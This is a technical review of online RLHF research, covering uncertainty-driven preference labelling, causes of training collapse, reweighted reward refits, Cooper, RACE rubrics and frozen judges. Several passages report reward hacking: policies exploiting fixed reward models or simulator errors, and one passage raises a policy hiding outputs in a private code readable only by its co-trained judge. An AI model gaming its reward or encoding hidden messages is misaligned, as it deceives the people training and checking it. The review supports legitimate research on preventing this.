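Asghari and colleagues compared this approach with three others, starting each time from the same nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, which had already learned to follow instructions from examples. The 200,000 training prompts covered topics such as writing, coding and science, and each provided one comparison.

| Procedure | Responses compared | Updates |
|---|---|---|
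| Offline | From the starting model | The reward model trains on all the labels and then stays fixed while the policy trains |
| Periodic | From the previous round's policy | Both models restart every 400 batches (25,600 labels) and train on all the labels so far |
| Online | From the current policy, in random pairs | Both models continue from their current weights after every batch of 64 labels |
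| Information-directed exploration | From the current policy, in the pairs the reward model is least sure about | As in the online procedure |

Periodic training gets better as the rounds get shorter, but the computation grows quickly because each round starts over and reprocesses all the earlier labels. Eight rounds covering about 200,000 labels process 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 blocks of 25,600 labels instead of 8. Restarting after every batch of 64 labels would require processing about 12,000 blocks. The online procedure avoids this repeated work by never restarting.

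### One online iteration

1. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the system picks two of the sixteen at random and obtains a comparison.
3. The 64 comparisons update the reward model.
4. The updated reward model scores the responses.
5. The policy trains on the pair that was compared and on the pair with the highest and lowest scores, taking each pair in both orders.
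6. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 new prompts. The same reward model scores them, and the policy trains on pairs chosen by score, without any new labels.

The next iteration begins with new responses, and the reward model changes again before it scores them, so training never uses a score from a reward model that has been replaced. Scoring the responses before step 3 would make every score one version out of date. After 20,000 labels, the reward model has changed about 310 times, so scores kept in a buffer would quickly go out of date.

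The system also has no critic whose estimates could become outdated when the reward model changes. It updates the policy with a variant of REINFORCE, using a comparison of two responses directly as the signal.

### The update rule

For a prompt *X* and two responses *Y* and *Y′*, the reward model predicts the probability *p* that a person would choose *Y*. The update to the policy's weights is

$$\Delta\theta = \Big(p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\nabla \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid X) \;+\; \beta \sum_{\ell} \pi_{\bar\theta}(Y_\ell)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(Y_\ell)$$

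where $Y_\ell$ is the response's token at position ℓ, given the text before it. (The original formula writes the second term as the gradient of a log ratio, which simplifies to this.)

Suppose the two responses score 2.0 and 1.2. Then *p* is 0.69, and without ε the signal is +0.19 for the better response and, when the pair is reversed, −0.19 for the worse one. Adding the same constant to both scores, such as 3, doesn't change the signal, as in P3O. Doubling the scores raises the signal to 0.33, but no amount of scaling can raise it above 0.5.

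The second term holds the policy near an anchor, $\bar\theta$, by making each token in the response more probable in proportion to the probability the anchor gives it. The anchor is a moving average of the policy's own weights:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \eta\,\bar\theta + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

With η = 0.99, for example, the latest 69 updates would contribute half of the anchor. The usual KL penalty discourages the policy from ever moving far from the starting model. A moving anchor slows each change but lets the policy keep moving in the same direction, so the policy can follow a reward that keeps changing. The anchor still reflects behaviour that earlier reward models scored highly, so the policy responds to a new reward with some delay.

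Asghari and colleagues call the small positive number ε an "affirmative nudge", and they found that the online procedure collapsed without it. If ε were 0.05, the two signals in the example would become +0.24 and −0.14.

### Choosing comparisons by uncertainty

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had already used uncertainty to choose comparisons while fitting a reward model, and needed far fewer comparisons as a result. They kept the language model fixed, whereas information-directed exploration applies the idea while both models are learning.

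The reward model has an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of its main network. Each adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trainable one, so their predictions tend to match where training labels have constrained them and to differ elsewhere. Together they increase the parameter count by well under 5%. For each prompt, the sixteen responses form 120 pairs, and the system requests a label for the pair whose predicted *p* varies most across the ensemble.

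If half the networks predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the variance is 0.16, but if they all predict 0.5, it is zero. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so PEBBLE's rule of choosing pairs closest to 0.5 would not distinguish them. A label settles a disagreement between the networks in the first case, whereas in the second the responses may be equally good. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative pair gave different answers, positive and neutral.

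The method can only choose among responses that the policy has generated. If the best response has a probability of one in a thousand, sixteen samples will include it only 1.6% of the time. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* raises this problem for online training in general.

### Fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000

Asghari and colleagues measured how often each trained model's response would win against the starting model's on 1,000 separate prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the offline procedure with 200,000. Periodic and plain online training also did better than offline training, but their gains were smaller.

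Part of the gain therefore comes from the choice of comparisons, and the rest comes from fresh responses and frequent updates. The ensemble version's reward model also had a more complex main network, but the researchers report that this change did not help the other procedures.

Earlier methods for choosing labels saved less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists one that needed 33–68% fewer labels and another that needed half as many. Asghari and colleagues report earlier gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts. A tenfold gain is unusually large, although the experiments differ too much to rank directly.

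They also predict that a million labels would give their method the same performance as a billion labels would give offline training, a thousandfold gain. This is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to each method's win rate *w* after *n* labels. No run had more than 200,000 labels, so the prediction extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data. Small errors in the exponents matter a great deal over that distance. If the gain is 10 at 20,000 labels, it reaches 1,000 at a million only if *b* is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. With a ratio of 1.9, the gain would be about 340.

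The preference labels came from a simulator rather than people. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback computed a preference probability for each pair, and the system sampled a label from that probability. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, calls the tenfold gain solid within this simulator but says the scaling law may not hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger starting models.

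The simulator makes the task easier in some ways. Its choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, as the reward model assumes. It also determines the final win rates, so a policy that learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes would appear to improve. It returns labels immediately, whereas human labelers would have to work through more than 300 batches to provide 20,000 labels, and each batch would be available only after the previous update. The Anthropic experiment with equal datasets was much smaller in scope, but it used human labels, and it supports the more modest claim that labels are more useful on recent responses.

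### Many responses for each label

The online system generates at least 2,048 responses for every 64 labels, or at least 32 per label, of which a labeler would see only two. The offline procedure needs about four per label, two for the comparison and two for training the policy. The online system therefore generates at least eight times as many responses for the same number of labels.

The online system uses more responses per label, but it needs far fewer labels to reach the same performance. It needs at least 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels, while the offline system needs about 800,000 for 200,000 labels. The online system may therefore not need more responses overall, although the paper plots performance only against the number of labels, and these counts leave out the compute used for training and scoring.

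The system uses each comparison for only one round of reward-model updates, but the label remains useful after a response is discarded because what the reward model learned from it affects the scores of all later responses. Asghari and colleagues also tried training the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model. This improved somewhat on offline training but was not competitive with their online method.

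The fresh responses also made labels more useful, since each comparison was between responses the policy was currently likely to write. QPA gained the same advantage from recent clips. This advantage counts against Lee and colleagues' argument that on-policy methods use labels poorly. An online language-model system could also keep and relabel old responses, which might reduce the compute needed for generation, but Asghari and colleagues report no such version.

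### Why earlier online methods collapsed

Without ε, online training improved the policy for a number of batches and then made it much worse. Keeping the best earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate reduced the damage, but neither worked as well as adding ε.

The paper doesn't show that the changing reward causes this collapse. With ε, the reward model changes just as often but the policy doesn't collapse, so a changing reward isn't enough to cause collapse by itself, though it could contribute. One test would be to train a policy without ε on the final reward model, kept frozen. If that policy also collapsed, a changing reward would not be necessary for collapse.

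Language models sometimes become unstable under a fixed reward. The Anthropic researchers stopped some of their 2022 runs early for this reason, especially with smaller models. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reviews logged runs on mathematical reasoning, and 23 of the 29 runs with more than one update per batch failed. These runs also differed in other settings, such as the starting model and maximum response length. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) found that reusing responses for more updates destabilised training more than splitting a larger batch of fresh responses into several updates. However, heavy reuse is unlikely to have caused the DeepMind collapse, because that system samples new responses for each policy update.

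The negative signals are another possible cause. On balance, ε makes the sampled responses more probable and weakens the push away from the worse one. Like a baseline, a constant such as ε would have no average effect on the gradient if responses were drawn at random from the current policy, but the system favours the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and samples only from the five most probable tokens at each position. Tian and colleagues traced a collapse in GRPO to responses with negative advantages, under a fixed reward. Asghari and colleagues don't test whether this happens in their system.

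Another possible explanation does involve updating the reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that the policy's responses become the reward model's next training data. An ordinary policy gradient treats the reward model as fixed, so it doesn't account for this influence. The policy can then concentrate on responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses can reinforce the errors.

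Their correction adds a term to the reward for how training on a response would change the reward model. In its simplest practical form, the term is proportional to the change in the response's score between two successive reward models:

$$r_t(x,y) - r_{t-1}(x,y)$$

If a response's score has just fallen from 2.0 to 1.5, the term is −0.5. The fall suggests that new labels are correcting an overestimate, so the policy should rely less on the remaining score. Here a change in the reward helps show where the reward model is wrong.

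In a small simulation, standard training approached the best action and then drifted away, while training with a correction reached it. This happened most often when the reward model was too small to represent the true preferences. The DeepMind reward model was also much smaller than the model that simulated the labels, so the same mechanism is plausible there.

Gauthier and colleagues then trained a one-billion-parameter language model and compared its answers with those of a model trained in the standard way. With a correction that used the true preferences, their model won 440 comparisons and lost 256. With a simpler, practical form of the correction, adapted for pairs, it had only a small advantage, winning 242 comparisons, losing 201 and tying 374. Neither experiment tested the DeepMind system.

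### Choosing prompts as well as responses

Asghari and colleagues request one label for every prompt and leave the choice of prompts to future work. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) cites their paper and adds a way to choose prompts. The current policy writes twenty responses to a prompt, and each network in a reward ensemble votes for the best one. The entropy of the votes is 0 if all the networks agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two responses. The system requests labels for the prompts with high entropy and lets the ensemble label the rest. The ensemble's labels train only the policy, because training the reward model on them would reinforce its own mistakes.

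On two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, AERO had higher win rates than online DPO and two other exploration methods for the same number of requested labels, up to about 30,000. Its labels also came from a reward model. Singhal and colleagues did not run the DeepMind method, so their results support choosing labels by uncertainty but do not confirm the tenfold gain. No independent team appears to have replicated that gain. Replication would be difficult because Asghari and colleagues state that they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results.

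## Reward models and rubrics trained alongside language models

The DeepMind system kept its reward model current with a steady supply of new preference labels. Other systems change the judge (a reward model, or a language model that grades responses against written criteria) during training without new human labels. Developers update the judge because its scores become less reliable as the policy produces responses less like those they trained the judge on.

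### Refitting to the same labels

More labels of the same kind don't solve this problem, because in the usual pipeline those labels all compare responses from the starting model (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Suppose a reward model for summaries learns only one number, the reward for each extra sentence. It trains on 100 pairs of summaries, and in each pair one summary is a sentence longer than the other. In 90 pairs both summaries are short, and people prefer the longer one 80% of the time. In the other 10 both are long, and people prefer the longer one only 20% of the time. Overall, people choose the longer summary in 74% of the pairs, so the best fit is log(0.74/0.26), or about +1.05 per sentence, and more labels in the same proportions would not change it. The policy therefore keeps adding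 sentences, even after most of its summaries are too long.

Ackermann and colleagues call such a reward model inconsistent. Even with unlimited labels and training, the policy may never reach the best behaviour. The argument assumes the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly. A model that learned separate numbers for short and long summaries could fit both, given enough labels for each.

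Their correction refits the reward model to the same labels but gives each pair an importance weight. With $\pi_1$ for the starting model and $\pi_i$ for the current policy, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_+)\,\pi_i(y_-)}{\pi_1(y_+)\,\pi_1(y_-)}$$

where $y_+$ is the preferred response and $y_-$ the other one. If 90% of the current policy's pairs would be long, each long pair in the example gets a weight of 9 and each short pair a weight of 1/9. The longer summary then wins only 26% of the weighted comparisons, and the fitted reward becomes −1.05 per sentence. The reward changes sign without a single new label. However, ten pairs now carry 90% of the weight, so the 100 labels are worth only about twelve.

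In the language-model experiments, PPO trained on 100,000 responses before each refit of the reward model. At each refit, Ackermann and colleagues changed the KL penalty to keep the policy close to its latest version instead of the starting model. They also discarded the critic, because its estimates were based on the old reward model. More frequent refits gave worse results, probably because a new critic is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 responses. The critic can therefore limit how often refitting the reward model helps PPO, even when every response is newly sampled.

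An eight-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and evaluated the final policies. The table gives percentage win rates against reference responses. The standard method was GRPO for the largest model and PPO for the others.

| Model and task | Standard method | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
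| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The gains are large for summaries but small for chat. Only the first row is an average of several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the results instead, two refits raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%.

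The weights probably explain little of this gain, because they were nearly equal in the refit. Raw weights for whole responses vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues capped each one at 10 and then raised it to the power of 0.001. The largest possible weight is therefore 10^0.001, or about 1.002, and a pair whose probability has fallen by a factor of 10^50 still has a weight of about 0.89.

A comparison of single runs supports the same conclusion. PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and 67.5% when only the KL penalty changed and the original reward model stayed in place. The full method won 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two, so the new penalty accounted for about two thirds of the gain with two refits. The comparison didn't include a refit with equal weights, so it doesn't separate the effect of the weighting from the effect of retraining the reward model.

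The full weights did work in a small task with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with four hidden units. There, the corrected method came close to the best policy after three rounds, while ordinary PPO stopped improving early.

### New training pairs without new human labels

Old labels contain little information about responses that the starting model would almost never write. *COOPER* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes new training pairs from the current policy's responses. It uses mathematics problems with known answers, so a program can do much of the labelling.

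The program, Math-Verify, applies fixed rules to extract an answer and compare it with the correct one. In a test on 1,098 responses, 96% of those it accepted were correct. But it accepted only 63% of the correct responses, because it often couldn't extract answers in unusual formats. Hong and colleagues trained a reward model that takes the problem, the correct answer and the response as input. It classified 89.4% of responses correctly, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify.

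Cooper uses the reward model to train the policy and the program to keep the reward model up to date. Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes sixteen responses to each problem, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. For each problem, the system picks a response at random from those that Math-Verify accepts.
3. An assistant language model rewrites this response so that it ends in a wrong answer. The system repeats this until Math-Verify rejects the result.
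4. The reward model trains to score the original above the rewritten version, with the same Bradley–Terry loss as in preference learning.

Problems for which this produces no valid pair are left out of step 4.

The two responses in a pair share much of their wording. If the reward model has come to favour a confident closing phrase and both responses contain it, the phrase largely cancels out of the difference between their scores, so the update makes the score depend more on the answer. The rejection in step 3 is weaker evidence than the acceptance in step 2, because 204 of the 738 responses the program rejected in the test were correct. Most rewritten responses are presumably wrong anyway, because the assistant changed the answer on purpose.

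Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with a fixed copy of the same reward model and with Math-Verify as the reward. The table shows average percent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Math-Verify | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

With the fixed reward model, Qwen's accuracy on MATH500, one of the five benchmarks, fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120 while the training reward rose to nearly 1.0, which is strong evidence of reward hacking. With Cooper, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%.

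The size of the collapse is uncertain. The paper's results table gives the fixed-reward run 29.7% on MATH500, a much larger drop than the training curve shows. The table also lists an average of 38.91% for this run, although the five scores average 29.2%. By either figure, the model ended up far worse than before training.

Hong and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is a fundamental problem of static reward models. Their comparison supports a narrower claim, because it shows that a fixed reward can work for a whole run if it is hard to exploit. Math-Verify was also a fixed reward, and training on it didn't collapse. Cooper beat Math-Verify by only about half a point on each model, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs. When the researchers rounded Cooper's scores to 0 or 1, its MATH500 accuracy was 57.15%, slightly below Math-Verify's 57.55%.

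Updating did not noticeably damage the reward model, whose accuracy on the test responses stayed near 89.7%. But this measure would not have revealed the hacking. The fixed reward model's accuracy on those responses stayed at 89.4% while the policy found other responses that the model scored too highly.

### Rubrics that change on a signal

Many writing and reasoning tasks have no single correct answer for a program to check. Developers can instead use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. A judge model reads the prompt, response and rubric, and returns a score. For a problem about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, one rubric required the right equations, a valid method, an explanation of why the best shape is a square, the answer of 144 square units and clear presentation.

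A rubric can stop distinguishing between responses as the policy improves. Once every response to the rectangle problem meets all five criteria, every response gets the same score, and the policy learns nothing from the group under GRPO. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how often this happened in a setup modelled on EvoLM, an earlier system that alternates between 50 steps of policy training and 50 steps of rubric training. Between 27% and 32% of groups had identical scores at the checkpoints up to step 800, rising to 44% at step 1,000.

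RACE alternates between policy training and rubric training, switching based on the scores. One Qwen3-8B model writes both the responses and the rubrics, and a frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters does the scoring. RACE tracks the share of response groups whose scores are high and nearly equal, and it switches to rubric training when the moving average of that share passes a threshold, initially 40%. It returns to policy training when the average rubric reward over the last five steps is no more than 0.005 above the average for the previous five. RACE adjusts both thresholds during the run to keep policy phases near 25 steps and rubric phases near 12.

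During policy training, RACE updates the policy only on groups of responses whose scores differ enough. If the scores are nearly equal although the responses differ, it stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for rubric training. If the responses are also nearly the same, it drops the group.

In rubric training, the model writes eight new rubrics for the prompt of each stored pair. The judge scores both responses under each rubric, and the rubric earns

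$$\frac{J(y_+) - J(y_-)}{\max(|m_\text{old}|,\ 0.05)}$$

limited to between −1 and 1. Here *J* is the judge's score under the new rubric, $y_+$ is the response that scored higher under the old rubric, and $m_\text{old}$ is the old gap between the two. If the old gap was 0.10 and a new rubric leads to scores of 0.85 and 0.80, the rubric earns 0.5. If it reverses the two scores, it earns −0.5.

This reward contains no outside information about which response is better. If the old rubric ranked a pair wrongly, rubric training reinforces the mistake. If it scored both responses the same, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides the order. Cooper's pairs are better grounded because a correct answer determines which response should score higher.

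After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM. RACE scored higher on all eight, by 0.1 to 4.7 points, and needed 200 rubric updates instead of 500. Chen and colleagues then changed how RACE switches between phases. The last column gives the average score on RewardBench2, which tests how well the rubrics help a judge pick out better responses.

| Version of RACE | Eight benchmarks | RewardBench2 |
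|---|---|---|
| Switching on signals | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| Fixed phases of 50 steps | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| Phases of random length | 71.4 | 45.3 |

The timing of the switches therefore seems to matter, but so do the target lengths. When Chen and colleagues kept the same signals but lowered the target lengths to 10 and 5 steps, the benchmark average fell to 71.4, removing nearly all of the advantage over fixed phases. EvoLM's figures also come from earlier reports.

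Fixed rubrics did fairly well. Policies trained on rubrics from an unchanging Qwen3-8B averaged 70.1, and those trained on rubrics from GPT-4.1 averaged 71.0, almost as high as EvoLM's average. RACE reduced the problem of identical scores, but they still occurred in 24.5% of its groups, with no upward trend. This was nearly always because all the responses scored at least 0.8.

### The case for a frozen judge

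A judge that changes can make training less stable, and one that learns from the policy's output can learn the policy's mistakes. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept their judge frozen in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* so that the training target would not shift. Their system trains language models on chemistry tasks that run in both directions, such as predicting a reaction's product and working out which ingredients would make a given product.

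The policy and the judge are separate copies of the model. Given a product, for example, the policy proposes ingredients, and the judge computes the probability of the original product given those ingredients. The reward is the average log probability per token, plus a bonus for valid chemical notation. A vague or wrong proposal gets a low reward because it makes the original product hard to recover.

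Freezing the judge makes particular sense here because, if both copies were trained to increase the same reward, the policy could learn to hide the product in a private code that only the updated judge could decode. With a frozen judge, the policy has to write something that the original model can interpret. Cooper needs this protection less because its reward model is trained on known answers, not rewarded for agreeing with the policy.

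Kong and colleagues did not test a judge that trains alongside the policy, which they describe as unexplored. Their results show that a frozen judge can work, but not that it works better than one trained with the policy. For one model, the share of round trips that exactly recovered the original rose from 55% to 82%, while the share of correct reaction predictions on a related dataset rose only from 56% to 60%. Agreement with the judge thus improved much more than accuracy, but accuracy did not collapse as it did with the frozen reward models in Atari games and in Hong and colleagues' comparison.

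A second version of the method does update the judge, but only between phases, so the reward stays fixed within each phase. After the policy has learned one direction, both copies restart from the improved model and swap roles, so the judge still benefits from what the policy has learned. On reaction data, performance rose in both directions over four repetitions. The gains were less steady when the model generated its own training data from a set of molecules.

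Another approach is to freeze the reward model and change only what is added to its score. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a language model periodically examines the policy's responses and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies the penalties to every response. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising its score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. Training with the penalties could continue for longer and gave better results. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the bad habits already found.

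### What rescoring old responses costs

Cooper, RACE and Ackermann and colleagues' method all change the reward during training, but none trains the policy on a large store of old responses. If they use old responses, it is to train the judge or the rubric writer.

| System | Old responses kept | Rescored after the reward changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues | All the labelled pairs, to refit the reward model | No, but the current policy recomputes their probabilities |
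| Cooper | None | No |
| RACE | Up to 2,048 pairs, to train the rubric writer | Yes, when drawn, under eight new rubrics |

Cooper scores each batch just before the policy trains on it and updates the reward model afterwards, so it doesn't need to rescore the batch. Rewriting responses and training the reward model take extra computation, which Hong and colleagues list as a limitation but don't measure.

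Each policy update in RACE needs 512 judge evaluations, one for each new response. A rubric update needs no new responses, but the judge scores both responses in 64 stored pairs under eight rubrics per pair, which takes 1,024 evaluations. Over 500 policy updates and 200 rubric updates, the judge performs 256,000 evaluations of new responses and about 205,000 of stored ones, so rescoring accounts for 44% of the total. This is practical with a judge of 1.7 billion parameters, but one with 70 billion would need about 41 times as much computation per token.

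Reading a stored response still takes much less computation than writing a new one. Ackermann and colleagues' timings give a rough idea of the difference. Computing the weights for about 557,000 stored responses took around 10 minutes with a one-billion-parameter model on eight graphics cards. Generating 100,000 new responses and training on them took 169 minutes on the same hardware, over 90 times as long per response.

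If the compute needed for scoring grows in proportion to the judge's size, rescoring a response with a judge about 90 times as large as the policy would take as much compute as generating a new response and training on it. A judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring would reach that point at a smaller size, because it would also have to generate text. None of these studies measures the compute needed to rescore with a large judge. For a reward model about the size of the policy, however, the timings suggest that the compute needed for rescoring is not by itself a strong reason to discard old responses.
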